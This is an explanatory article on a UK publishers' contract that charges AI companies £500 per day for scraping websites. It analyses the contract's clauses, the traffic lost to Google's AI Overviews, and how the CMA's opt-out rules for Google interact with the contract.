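# Billing AI companies for scraping: the Search-Only Contract and the plan to sue over unpaid invoices

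## What the publishers announced in June 2026, and why

The Search-Only Contract is a set of website terms that lets search engines index a site and people read it for non-commercial purposes. It sets a standard price of £500 for other uses, above all use by artificial intelligence companies. The Movement for an Open Web (MOW), a UK campaign group, launched the contract on 15 June 2026 and offers it free to any website owner. Thirty-one UK websites had adopted the terms before the launch, including the consumer technology site Trusted Reviews, the cycling site road.cc and Football Italia.

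The publishers plan to collect the money as an ordinary debt. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026), in the trade paper Press Gazette, describes the steps. A publisher gathers proof that an AI company has used its work, which MOW says it can do by questioning the company's chatbot, and then sends the company an invoice. If the company does not pay, the publisher files a claim, which costs around £50, in the county court, the civil court for everyday disputes in England and Wales. If the publisher wins and is still not paid, it can send bailiffs to the company's UK offices. Ponsford reported a typical charge of £500 per article, although the contract counts 24-hour periods of access.

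James Rosewell and Tim Cowen (spelled "Cowan" in some reports) founded MOW in 2020. According to MediaCat's *Publishers take on gen-AI giants… with CCJs*, their first target was Privacy Sandbox, Google's since largely abandoned project to change how advertisers track people across the web. Cowen is a competition lawyer, and the group has mostly taken its complaints to regulators. In June 2025 it joined the Independent Publishers Alliance and the campaign group Foxglove in a complaint about Google's AI summaries to the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. The contract, by contrast, lets a publisher act without waiting for a regulator. The fee is mostly a way to put pressure on the AI companies. Rosewell told MediaCat, "I'm not holding my breath for my 500 quid," but he hopes that enough small claims will bring the companies to negotiate licences with the publishers.

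Five industry bodies commented on the contract at its launch, with varying support, and none offered in these statements to pay for a legal claim. In *Movement for Open Web (MOW) launches ‘Search only Contract’ over AI Harvesting*, the announcement as shared with members of the Professional Publishers Association (PPA), the press regulator Impress supported the contract "wholeheartedly" and the Football Writers' Association recommended it to its members. Lindsey Clay of Thinkbox, which promotes television advertising, said every professional publisher should applaud it. The Association of Online Publishers was less enthusiastic. It encouraged publishers to use the initiatives open to them and described the contract as one of these. The PPA's chief executive, Sajeeda Merali, called it "an interesting approach" and added that there would be others.

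### Crawlers, robots.txt and AI Overviews

A crawler, or bot, is a program that automatically requests web pages in large numbers and keeps what comes back. This copying is called "scraping". Website owners have long used a small text file, robots.txt, to list crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should stay out of. A compliant crawler reads the file before it fetches anything else. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found the file on 94 per cent of some 12.9 million sites.

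However, robots.txt cannot block a request. Crawler operators choose whether to comply, and the system works only for crawlers that identify themselves, which Calvano notes some don't do. The file also has no legal force of its own, a weakness that PPC Land (2026) focused on in its launch-day report. MOW tries to address this by having the file point to a contract.

Crawlers collect pages for several purposes, which the contract treats differently. For search indexing, a company copies pages to record what each one contains and link to it in search results. For training, it uses the copied text to build or adjust an AI model. When OpenAI's crawler GPTBot appeared, The Information reported that it gathers data that may improve the company's future models. Retrieval happens when someone asks a chatbot a question and the system fetches a page, or a stored copy of one, to help compose the answer.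 Training can use a single copy of an article, but retrieval may fetch the same article again for every user who asks about it, which can put a heavy load on a website.

Google's AI Overviews combine these activities on the search page. For some searches, Google now shows a summary that its AI has written from other people's pages, usually above the ordinary results and with links to some of those pages. Publishers had no easy way to refuse. The Media Leader's *How publishers are fighting to protect their copyright from AI companies* explained that Google's crawler serves both search and AI, so a site that blocked it would also drop out of Google Search. In June 2026 the UK competition regulator ordered Google to offer publishers a separate choice about AI use, but the order doesn't cover payment. Cowen complained in MediaCat's *Study* that it "doesn't provide a mechanism for monetisation".

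Publishers had put up with search crawlers because search sent them readers. Doug Leeds, co-founder of the licensing organisation Really Simple Licensing, told the Reuters Institute that the internet had an "implied contract" in which a search engine took a little of a site's content and sent back traffic, which the site could turn into income through advertising, subscriptions or sales. Publishers object that AI companies take the content and send hardly anyone back.

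### How much traffic the publishers are losing

The best evidence on AI Overviews is a field experiment by two economists, Agarwal and Sen (2026), reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of three groups and recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95 per cent of the people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but so many dropped out or bypassed it that Agarwal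 and Sen treat that part of the experiment as exploratory.

Google produced an AI Overview for about 41 per cent of searches, according to the paper's June revision, which PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* describes. On those searches, people who could see the summary clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.37 times per search, 39.8 per cent less than the 0.62 times for people who could not see it. (The April draft had 0.38 and 0.61.) The share of searches that ended without a visit to an outside site was 73 per cent with the summary and 54 per cent without it. Where Google had no summary to show, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference.

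The experiment did not support Google's argument that the remaining clicks are worth more. Visitors in both groups stayed on the sites about as long and turned back about as often. People who saw the summaries did not rate their searches as more satisfying or the information as better. Ad clicks did not change measurably.

The 39.8 per cent applies only to searches with an AI Overview, so it is not a publisher's total loss. A loss of 0.25 clicks on 41 per cent of searches averages about 0.10 clicks across all searches. The control group averaged 0.53, so outside websites lost roughly a sixth of the clicks they would have had from Google without the summaries. According to Digiday, the PPA told the UK regulator in 2025 of similar losses, with click-through rates for many of its members' titles falling by 10 to 25 per cent in a year even where their search rankings held steady.

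Other studies also suggest that AI summaries reduce traffic, but they disagree about how much. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found AI Overviews on only 18 per cent of searches. Users clicked a search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one, and they followed a link to a source cited in the summary 1 per cent of the time. The study was observational, so part of the gap may come from the kind of question that prompts a summary. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French as Google introduced the feature in different places at different times. They estimated a loss of about 5 per cent. Because they counted all search visits, their estimate is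 comparable with the sixth rather than the 39.8 per cent, but it is still much smaller. Wikipedia may not be typical of commercial publishers. Agarwal and Sen's volunteers were all American and all used desktop computers, so their behaviour may differ from that of British readers.

MOW's announcement gave a much larger figure, saying that some publishers' visits from Google had fallen by over 60 per cent. Even when an AI Overview was at the very top of the page, clicks in the April draft fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, a little under half. A publisher that has lost 60 per cent has therefore most likely also lost readers for other reasons, such as a lower ranking or people taking their questions to a chatbot.

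### What happened at Trusted Reviews

Scraping by chatbot companies is a separate complaint, and campaigners most often cite the case of Trusted Reviews. Its owner, Candr Media, employs 25 full-time staff and around 100 part-timers and freelancers, and tests products for weeks before publishing a review. Candr's chief executive, Chris Dicker, says AI bots hit the site 1.6 million times on 16 August 2025 and that it went down more than once that day. At the time, the site usually received 70,000 to 100,000 AI bot hits a day. By June 2026, it was receiving about 200,000 a day.

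Accounts of that August day differ slightly. *AI bots bombard publisher websites with ‘no meaningful value exchange’* (Tobitt) gives 1.6 million as the total for AI scraping, without attributing it all to one company, and reports Dicker's estimate that 603 people came to the site from ChatGPT and similar services. In *Publishers versus bots* (Ponsford, 2026), Dicker attributes all 1.6 million requests to OpenAI, and the number of visitors is about 300, from ChatGPT. The visitor counts are compatible, since the 300 could be part of the 603. OpenAI was probably the main source of the requests but perhaps not the only one. Dicker's figures from Tollbit, a company that monitors bots and charges them for access, showed OpenAI fetching pages against robots.txt instructions 12.2 million times over three months, compared with 2.8 million for Meta and 2.4 million for Amazon.

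OpenAI replied publicly. Varun Shetty, its head of media partnerships, pointed out that the site's robots.txt file allowed the company's OAI-SearchBot crawler and that Dicker could block it. Dicker answered that the traffic came from a different OpenAI bot, ChatGPT-User, which the file already blocked. By his account, the requests were mostly to fetch pages to answer users' questions, so the 1.6 million figure measures load on the site, not the number of articles copied.

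The load still costs money. Candr's hosting bill was set to rise, and Dicker said other members of the Independent Publishers Alliance faced thousands of pounds a year in extra charges. Stuart Forrest of the magazine publisher Bauer Media was less sure that scraping was yet a heavy expense for many publishers. He objected instead to the lack of any return, citing figures from the software company Ahrefs for 44,000 websites, in which Google supplied 42 per cent of referral traffic and ChatGPT 0.2 per cent. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, said in June 2026 that OpenAI crawled 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher, up from 250 six months earlier, and that Google crawled 18, up from six. Prince has a commercial interest, since Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots, but his ratio for OpenAI is close to the 1,888 scrapes per visitor that Dicker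 reported for AI bots in a week of August 2025.

### Why the campaign chose contract law

Several of the campaigners call this theft. Cowen spoke of "Google's theft of publisher content", Clay of "theft in plain sight", and Dicker of "the biggest copyright theft in history". If they are right about copyright, the obvious course is to sue for infringement, as large publishers have done. A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of The New York Times, said in June 2026 that the paper had spent more than $20 million in two and a half years on its cases against OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. A company of Candr's size cannot afford litigation on that scale.

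A copyright claim might also fail. Courts in Britain, Europe and the United States are still working out how copyright applies to AI, and copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts. If a reviewer spends two weeks testing a phone's battery life, a chatbot that reports the result in different words may have taken the most valuable part of the review without infringing copyright. Some technology companies are already arguing in court that copyright doesn't cover facts.

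Competition law has not offered publishers a quick alternative. Penske Media, a large American publisher, sued Google in September 2025 over AI Overviews, arguing that Google had broken the old exchange of content for traffic. *Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that Judge Amit Mehta had dismissed the case after finding no agreement to sell Penske traffic. The American antitrust ruling does not bind an English county court, but it illustrates how little a publisher can rely on an unwritten bargain.

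MOW's contract is an attempt to set written terms for AI companies' access to publishers' sites. The Independent Media Association's *Publishers strike back against AI harvesting with new legal contract* describes the appeal of this approach. A publisher has to prove that it set terms, that the company accessed the site and that the company broke the terms, but not that anyone infringed a copyright. However, a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the parties to it. Dicker maintains that AI companies "agree to the terms the moment they access our site", and the whole claim for £500 depends on a judge accepting that.

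## What the contract says and how the fee is counted

Helicopter Investor, a trade publication about the helicopter business, has the full text of the contract on its website. On 1 June 2026, two weeks before the launch, its *Search Only Terms Contract* had 22 clauses and an annex of definitions, but no version number. MOW does number its versions: the launch publicity pointed to version 2, and by late November 2026 51Degrees, a software company whose tools write robots.txt files, was linking to version 3. The clause numbers and wording below come from the June copy, and the later versions may differ. A publisher that makes a claim has to rely on the version its site linked to on the day of the visit. It should be possible to show the wording of that version, because 51Degrees' *Robots.txt* describes such files of terms as "immutable", so each numbered version should stay unchanged.

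Under clause 4.1, accessing the website "constitutes acceptance of this Contract", so a visitor does not have to click anything to accept the terms. Clause 2.4 makes the contract binding between the website's owner and every "Accessing Party". Annex A defines an Accessing Party as any person or entity that accesses the site, directly or indirectly, and explicitly includes AI systems and crawlers. Access covers requesting, loading or crawling a page, as well as "use" of the site's content. By visiting, the party also agrees to submit to the courts of England and Wales (clause 22.2).

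### What costs £500 and what is free

Clause 4.3 charges every visitor £500 for each "Access Event", or a different sum if the website's own terms set one, payable immediately as a debt. An Access Event is a 24-hour period that begins when a party first visits. Clause 4.4 waives the fee for search indexing and for non-commercial use, as long as the visitor complies with the rest of the contract. If the visitor breaks a condition, clauses 2.7.1 and 4.4.1 end the waiver automatically and the fee becomes due. A search engine that indexed a page for free in June could therefore owe £500 for that visit in September if it had since used its copy for something else.

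Non-commercial use mainly means personal reading. It also covers assistive technology, such as a program that reads pages aloud to a blind person. The program may use AI as long as it delivers the content unaltered and preserves the publisher's direct relationship with the reader.

The contract defines search narrowly. A search engine's crawler may download public pages, follow their links and load whatever else it needs to display them properly (clause 4.6.1). The company may store this material only to run its search service, and its results must consist mainly of unaltered links, titles and short excerpts that send people to the original page. It may not write new titles or summaries. An AI Overview clearly falls outside this definition. On a strict reading, so does an ordinary search result with a rewritten headline, although the publishers are not really complaining about those.

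Others have defined search in much the same way. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working on a vocabulary for publishers to state how they would like AI systems to use their material. In one draft, an AI system's output counted as search only if it linked to the source and presented the material in verbatim excerpts, not summaries. The vocabulary would let publishers state a preference but not charge a fee.

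In clause 3, the publisher rejects changes Google made to its terms and guidelines in 2023. According to the clause, Google's earlier terms allowed it to crawl and index pages, and the 2023 changes extended this to AI-generated answers in search results. The publisher calls the changes abusive and void, and says its own contract will govern if Google tries to rely on them. Rosewell was referring to these changes when he told MediaCat that indexing was fine "according to Google's pre-2023 definition of search".

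Clause 3 does not identify Google's documents by title or date, which leaves room for argument about what changed. Also, one side cannot settle a conflict between two sets of standard terms by declaring that its own terms prevail. However, a publisher may not need the clause, because the contract's definition of search already excludes summaries, whatever Google's terms allowed in 2022.

Clause 7.3 prohibits a company from training or fine-tuning a model on the publisher's content, putting the content in a dataset, testing AI systems with it, or turning it into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software uses to compare passages of text by meaning. The clause also prohibits using the content for "enriching" what an AI system generates, which presumably covers retrieval.

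A company that pays the £500 still has no right to do any of these things. Under clause 2.6, payment "does not grant any right to use, reproduce, or exploit" the content, and clause 2.10 preserves the publisher's copyright claims. Cowen's statement in the PPA announcement that the contract "puts a price on content usage by AI" is therefore misleading. The £500 pays for the visit, and the company needs a separate written agreement to use what it took. The Independent Media Association (IMA) was more accurate when it wrote that training and AI search summaries require "a paid agreement with the publisher". An AI company has little reason to pay voluntarily if it can still face a copyright claim afterwards.

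### The demands for information

Publishers can rarely see what happens to a page after a crawler has taken it, and several clauses are meant to compensate for that. Under clause 4.7, a visitor must disclose on written request how it accessed, stored and used the content. If the publisher reasonably suspects unlicensed access, clause 11 also lets it demand complete training datasets, training logs, the model design and sample outputs. The publisher may treat a failure to answer as evidence of unlicensed access.

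Two more clauses shift the burden of proof to the company. Clause 12.2 presumes that the publisher's count of Access Events is right unless the company disproves it with "clear and verifiable evidence". The count must be reasonable and based on server logs or other technical evidence. Under clause 17, if a watermark or similar marker from the site appears in an AI system's output, the company must prove that it did not use the content.

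These clauses would help a publisher a great deal against a company that had signed them, but much less against one that denies having agreed to anything, because the duty to disclose and the presumption both depend on the disputed contract. They are also broad enough to damage the publisher's case. Training logs and model designs are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so demanding all of them over a £500 debt looks disproportionate. The duty in clause 4.7 applies even to visitors who have done nothing wrong, because it is a condition of free access. A search engine could therefore lose its waiver just for ignoring a letter.

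The contract also reserves remedies that go far beyond an invoice. Clause 16 labels any model developed with the site's content without permission a "Contaminated Model". Under clause 19, the publisher may ask a court to order the company to retrain the model or destroy its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Clause 15 provides for orders requiring internet providers to block a company's sites. But the contract can't give a court the power to make these orders, and clause 19 applies only "to the fullest extent permitted by applicable law". The campaign's plan to claim small debts doesn't depend on these remedies.

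### A charge per day, not per article

The June copy of the contract does not include the £500 per article that Ponsford reported at the launch. PPC Land repeated the figure and reasoned that a site scraped thousands of times could build up a large claim. Under the contract, however, a company owes one fee for each 24-hour period, whether it takes one page or the whole site. MOW's announcement referred to a charge for "non-permitted site access" and did not mention articles.

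The two methods sometimes give the same total. A company that visits on 20 separate days owes 20 × £500, or £10,000, however many pages it copies, and 20 articles at £500 each also come to £10,000. In other cases the totals are far apart. The table below compares the two methods and a third possibility, a charge for every request. It assumes that copying an article takes one request, that a per-article charge applies once to each different article, and that visits on different days are at least 24 hours apart.

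| What one company does | £500 per article | £500 per Access Event | £500 per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 1 article on one day | £500 | £500 | £500 |
| Copies 20 articles on one day | £10,000 | £500 | £10,000 |
| Copies a new article on each of 20 days | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Fetches the same article on each of 20 days | £500 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Makes 200,000 requests in one day | Depends on the number of articles | £500 | £100 million |

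The last row uses the daily number of AI bot visits to Trusted Reviews in June 2026. Those visits come from several companies' bots. If there were ten companies, the site could charge ten fees, or £5,000 a day. Charging for every request would come to £36.5 billion a year for a single website, which a judge is unlikely to award.

Even so, a company that visits every day for a year owes £182,500 to each site. In his later article, Ponsford wrote that Dicker could send "thousands of invoices for £500 per article". The fee is per day, not per article, but the number of invoices is plausible. Dicker named ten third-party scrapers, companies that copy websites and sell the content on, and the article also mentioned OpenAI, Google and Meta. If all 13 visited Trusted Reviews every day, the site could issue its thousandth invoice on the 77th day.

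The flat fee of £500 a day costs light users the most per request. A company that makes 200,000 requests in a day pays a quarter of a penny for each, while one that fetches a single page pays £500 for it. The fee also gives companies a reason to copy everything at once. Trusted Reviews has been publishing since 2003, but a company collecting text for training could download the whole site within 24 hours, if the server allowed it, and owe £500. The operator of a chatbot that fetched one review a day to answer questions would owe £182,500 over a year. The contract therefore suits a publisher worried mainly about retrieval much better than one worried mainly about training.

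A publisher that prefers to charge per article would have to say so in its own terms. Clause 4.3 lets a site set a different amount there, but it is less clear whether the site can also change the unit. If the contract and the site's terms used different units, the AI company could also dispute which unit applies.

The contract defines its billing unit inconsistently. Clause 4.2 starts the 24 hours when a party "initially Accesses" the site, but Annex A defines an Access Event as the 24 hours after "any instance of Access". Taken literally, the annex would let every request start a new period, so 200,000 requests would produce 200,000 overlapping Access Events and, at £500 each, a bill of £100 million. "Initially" could instead mean that a company, which makes only one initial visit, owes the fee only once, however often it returns. Clause 12.1 counts against this second reading, because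 it lets a publisher recover debt accumulated from one party's Access Events.

The most sensible reading of the contract is one fee for each 24-hour period. This is also the safest reading for a publisher, since English courts may resolve a real ambiguity in standard terms against the side that wrote them. The period runs from the first request, not from midnight. A crawler that visits at 11 pm on Monday and again at 1 am on Tuesday triggers one fee, so an invoice has to be based on the times of requests as well as their dates.

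It is also unclear whether a company's crawlers count as one party or several. Software cannot owe a debt, so the debtor is presumably the company that runs the crawler. But Annex A counts a crawler as an Accessing Party, and clause 4.2 charges each party separately. OpenAI runs at least three bots: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. If all three visited on the same day and none qualified for the waiver, a publisher might try to charge £1,500 instead of £500, though the smaller claim would be easier to defend.

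### Whether the visit or the use creates the debt

Rosewell and the contract also differ on what a company is paying for. He told MediaCat that access does not break the contract but "the use of that information" does. Dicker similarly said at the launch that AI companies break the terms by using the content. In the June copy, however, access creates the debt, and the waiver then cancels it for permitted visitors. The notice to AI companies on Trusted Reviews follows the contract. Its wording, "access to the website is governed by a contractual payment obligation", is almost identical to clause 2.5.1.

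If an AI company's crawler downloads a review for a training dataset and the company then deletes it unused, the company owes nothing by Rosewell's account. Under the contract it owes £500, because the crawler was not indexing for search and so the visit was not free. Rosewell's account fits the contract better for a search engine, whose visit is free until the company uses the content for something else.

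The contract's definition of "Access" includes the "act of use". On this reading, a company that answers a question from a stored copy has accessed the content again and might owe another £500 for that day, even if it didn't revisit the website. Under a narrower reading, it would owe only the fee for its original visit. But few people would expect "access" to include using a stored copy.

Whether the debt arises from the visit or from the later use of the content affects what a publisher has to prove. The publisher can start from its server logs to prove a visit, but to prove use it needs evidence of what the company did afterwards, such as a chatbot's answer. The distinction may also affect whether the £500 is enforceable, because English law is stricter about sums payable for breaking a contract than about prices. When campaigners describe the fee as a charge for breach, they weaken the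 argument that it is simply the price of a visit.

### Who else would owe the fee

MOW wrote the contract with AI companies in mind, but the fee applies to anyone outside the waiver, which covers "personal, non-commercial use". Someone reading a trade site such as Helicopter Investor at work may well fall outside it. A broker who reads an article there to help price a helicopter is reading for business and, on the contract's plain words, owes £500 for the day. If 20 employees of one firm do this on the same day, the total is £500 if the employer is the Accessing Party, or £10,000 if each employee is.

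The broker can reply that Annex A includes companies among the possible non-commercial users and lets the definition operate alongside the website's own terms. A trade site can therefore state in those terms that reading at work is free, and it would be wise to. Publishers are very unlikely to bill their own readers, but if most of a site's readers owe money under the terms, an AI company's lawyer could argue that nobody meant the terms seriously.

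Readers at home could also lose the waiver, because Annex A excludes from non-commercial use any "free or bundled software" or other technology that features AI summaries. Opening a review in a browser with a built-in summary button could be enough, even if the reader never presses it. MOW presumably meant to exclude the companies that make such software, not the people who use it, but the wording does not distinguish between them.

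Under the contract, an archive that saves web pages for the public record owes £500 for each 24-hour period in which it visits, even if it calls itself a non-commercial user. Clause 4.5 prohibits systematic downloading unless it is strictly for search indexing, clause 7.1 prohibits scraping for other purposes without written authorisation, and breaking either clause ends the fee waiver. A publisher that wants its pages archived could let the archive in through robots.txt, and the 51Degrees tool for writing the file lists archiving as a separate category. That permission may not cancel the fee, because clause 2.8 requires an "express, written, agreement" for any further rights.

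A university researcher who only reads articles for a study can probably claim non-commercial use, but one who downloads 5,000 of them for computer analysis breaks the same rule on systematic downloading that the archive breaks. Clause 7.3 also prohibits building datasets and testing AI systems, with no exception for research. Downloading all 5,000 articles in one day would cost £500, but spreading the work over 20 days to spare the publisher's server would cost £10,000.

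The researcher has a defence that a commercial AI company lacks. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research. Under the same section, a contract term that would prevent or restrict such copying is unenforceable. A publisher could reply that the £500 is a charge for access and doesn't restrict copying, but it would be hard to defend the ban on building datasets that way.

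The publishers care most about search engines that reuse their search index for AI answers, as Google does for AI Overviews. Once Google puts a publisher's article into an AI summary, the waiver ends, but it is uncertain how many fees Google then owes. Clause 4.4.1 makes the fee payable for "each relevant Access Event" but does not define "relevant". Suppose Google has visited a site every day for a year and used one article in one summary. The publisher could claim £500 for every visit, or £182,500 in total. Google could answer that only the visit that collected the article is relevant, so it owes £500.

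If the publisher had not used the opt-out required by the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the June order from the UK competition regulator, the CMA, Google could also argue that by leaving its content in, the publisher permitted the use. MOW maintains that publishers can stay in Google's AI services and set their terms through the contract. Clause 2.8 supports MOW, since the publisher has not given express written agreement, but only if the contract binds Google. Robots.txt may add to the confusion, because the 51Degrees tool lets in crawlers that serve both search and AI training and adds a warning in a comment. A publisher could therefore admit a crawler in its own file and then bill the crawler's owner.

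Search engines also supply their results to other companies. The News Media Alliance, the American publishers' trade body, complained in *Wholesaling of Search Indexes* (2025) that traditional search engines were reselling content they had copied for indexing. Brave's *Search API Terms of Use* (2026) set the conditions on which other companies' software can query its search engine, and cover "Generated Results" as well as ordinary search results. A page that a search engine collected for free could therefore end up in another company's chatbot.

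Under the contract, the search engine would owe the fee because it used its copy for more than search. The chatbot's owner would owe a second £500 even though it never visited the site, because Annex A makes it an Accessing Party if it used the content and can access the site "indirectly". To award that second fee, a judge would have to find that the company had accepted the site's terms without visiting it.

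## Adding the contract to a website without losing search traffic

MOW hosts the contract on its own website, so a publisher adopts it by linking to it. The launch announcement that the PPA shared with its members suggested putting the link in robots.txt, in the site's terms of use and footer, or in all three. A publisher that expects to go to court should use all three, because each reaches visitors that the others miss.

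### Posting the price and the notice

The publisher should decide on the fee first. If it wants to charge something other than £500, it has to state the amount in the site's own terms before the visits it wants to bill for. The copy of the contract on MOW's website will still show £500, so it makes sense to repeat the site's own price beside every link to the contract. Any exceptions also go in the site's terms.

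The link in robots.txt goes on a line starting with #, which marks it as a comment that people can read and crawlers skip. Cloudflare uses the same method for its Content Signals Policy, which explains a site's conditions for search and AI use. Each robots.txt file covers only the host it sits on. PPC Land reports that the cycling publisher F-At has put the contract on road.cc, off.road.cc and ebiketips.co.uk, so F-At would need the link in three files.

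A comment does not change the instructions to crawlers, so it cannot take a site out of search. But a site can still drop out because of a mistake elsewhere in the file or another blocking tool that the publisher installs at the same time. In July 2026 The Media Leader reported that Cloudflare would soon block multi-purpose crawlers by default on new customers' pages that carry advertising. Google's crawler is one of these, so a publisher that signs up with Cloudflare to keep AI bots out should check that setting first.

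Robots.txt is the best place to notify a company that runs crawlers about the contract. Its engineers have to write software that looks for the file on every site, and the site's server log can show that the company fetched the notice before it took the articles. A footer link is easier to miss, because nobody at the company looks at the page as a reader would. The crawler may never open the linked terms either, since a search crawler has a "crawl budget", which the web standards body W3C describes as a limit on how many addresses it can fetch in one session.

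However, some crawlers ignore robots.txt and still download the footer with every article. Clause 10 of the contract also allows notices in HTTP headers, which are lines of data that a server sends with each file. A header would reach a bot that fetches a file without a footer, such as a PDF or a news feed. Whether any of these notices binds the company is a separate legal question.

### The records to keep

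A claim may reach a judge a year after the visit, and the site and the contract may both have changed by then. The publisher needs dated copies of both as they appeared on the day of the visit.

| What to keep | What it proves later |
|---|---|
| The site's terms, with the fee | The price on the day of the visit |
| The version of the contract that the site linked to | The wording that the company is supposed to have accepted |
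| Each version of robots.txt | That the notice was where crawlers look |
| The article as published, with its footer | What the company could have copied, and that the page carried the link |
| The date and time when the terms went live | That the visit came after the terms |

The publisher should save a new set whenever any of these changes. Clause 2.12 makes visitors responsible for checking the contract for updates, but MOW's new versions do not reach a site automatically. A site that linked to version 2 at the launch stays on that version until the publisher changes the link. Copies made by an outsider, such as a solicitor or a web archive, are harder to dispute than the publisher's own.

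A publisher cannot charge for requests made before the contract went live. If Trusted Reviews adopted the terms after its crash in August 2025, as seems likely, it cannot charge for that day's requests. If an AI company copied a site's whole archive years ago, the publisher could bill only for use of that copy after the contract went live, which is a weaker claim than one for a recent visit.

### Existing terms and AI licences

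Clause 2.11 of the Helicopter Investor copy makes the contract the "sole governing contractual instrument" for access to the site and excludes third-party terms unless the website's owner has agreed to them in writing. MOW therefore oversimplifies when it describes the contract as compatible with all existing website terms and any content licence.

The site's own terms, which are not third-party terms, cover the same visits as the contract. A judge would probably try to read the two documents together, but where they conflict, an AI company will probably rely on whichever suits it. For example, if a trade site's old terms let visitors download pages for "internal business use" without charge, the company could say that this was all it did. The publisher should remove such permissions and add a sentence to its terms saying which document prevails.

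An existing AI licence should still apply, because clauses 2.8, 2.11 and 4.1 all make exceptions for written agreements. But the exception in clause 4.1 is for an agreement between the website's owner and the visiting party, so it matters which companies signed the licence. A publisher's parent company might have signed with an AI company's Irish subsidiary, while an American affiliate runs the crawler. Read literally, the contract would then charge the affiliate £500 a day for content that its group already pays for. A sensible publisher wouldn't send that invoice on purpose, but one that generates invoices automatically from its server logs might send it by accident.

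A publisher that already licenses its articles to an AI company should check the licence before adding the contract. It should confirm which companies, crawlers and contractors the licence covers, when it ends, whether it allows crawling or only a feed of articles, and whether permission to train a model extends to retrieval. Some licences may also bar the publisher from imposing further terms or charges, in which case billing the licensee could be a breach. The simplest precaution is to exempt the licensee from the contract by name, in writing.

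Syndication can cause the same problem. If a publisher supplies its articles to a database or news aggregator that may sublicense them, an AI company could have permission to use them without the publisher knowing.

### What Google must let publishers refuse

Many publishers will worry most about Google, which sends them most of their search readers and could rank their sites lower or stop indexing them if they send it a bill. MOW's answer relies on the competition regulator, the CMA.

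In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator impose binding rules called conduct requirements. It imposed the first on 3 June 2026. The *Publisher CR Notice* requires Google to give publishers effective controls to stop its generative AI from using content that its search crawler collects. The controls must cover training and "grounding" (using pages to compose or check an answer). They apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to products outside search such as the Gemini assistant.

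Google offers two controls. The first, Google-Extended, is a name that publishers can list in robots.txt. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA expects it to cover training for all these products, and grounding outside search. As Search Engine Journal points out, it has never kept a site out of AI Overviews or AI Mode. The second control, which does, is a setting Google has added to Search Console, its free service for website owners. It is under Settings, in a section called "Search generative AI", according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Google includes every site by default, and the owner can change that there.

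A change to the setting generally takes a few days to take effect, according to Google's help page. If the owner has registered a section of the site separately, that section follows the wider site's setting unless someone has given it its own. A publisher can therefore exclude one directory and leave the rest in, but excluding the whole domain may miss a section with its own setting. In October, *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google had added information about such overrides.

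Google began testing the setting on the day of the CMA's decision. *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google was extending it worldwide by 31 August. The legal duty took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers exclude single pages. The CMA's nine months apply only to this page-level control and run from June, whereas The Media Leader gave a longer timetable of six months and then a further nine.

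Google's duty to honor the opt-out covers only what it shows to people in the UK. Google does not have to remove content already in its models, and the CMA's notes let it use open datasets of legally obtained content. It may not, however, knowingly pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out.

Opting out may not bring many readers back either. Google can still write a summary from competitors' pages and show it above the publisher's ordinary link. Google warned in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that sites that opt out will get no traffic from its AI features. Some publishers told the CMA that reasons like these might make them feel unable to opt out.

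The requirement does not make Google pay for anything. Some respondents to the consultation asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA replied that the controls would improve publishers' bargaining position and that it would bring forward further measures "if needed". Cowen called the remedy "likely ineffective" and three years too late. Dicker complained in July that Google was not sharing enough data for publishers to decide whether to opt out. Google has since been rolling out reports on how sites perform in its AI features. The CMA expects the figures to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode (*The publisher conduct requirement*, 2026), so a publisher may not be able to judge either one separately.

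### Whether adoption is "risk free"

In paragraph 9 of the June notice, the CMA bans Google from penalising publishers for "using the controls described in paragraph 3", for example by ranking them lower in ordinary search results. MOW said in its announcement that this ban made the contract "risk free for publishers", but sending an invoice is not one of those controls.

MOW suggests two ways to combine the contract with Google's opt-out. A publisher can opt out of Google's AI and use the contract against other companies, in which case the CMA's ban protects it from being punished for opting out. Or it can stay in and bill Google, but paragraph 9 does not protect it then, because it has not opted out. If a publisher opts out and also invoices Google for earlier use, Google is not allowed to punish it for opting out, but paragraph 9 does not mention invoices.

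Even for opt-outs, the protection depends largely on Google's purpose. According to the CMA's notes, Google should not use ranking signals meant to push opted-out content down, but it may be unable to prevent every "second order" effect. As a possible example, Google said during the consultation that some of the models behind its AI features also help with ranking, so withholding content from their training could make it harder to judge how relevant that content is. The CMA thought it could mitigate this risk. A publisher whose traffic fell would still struggle to tell whether Google had penalised it for opting out or the drop was a side effect.

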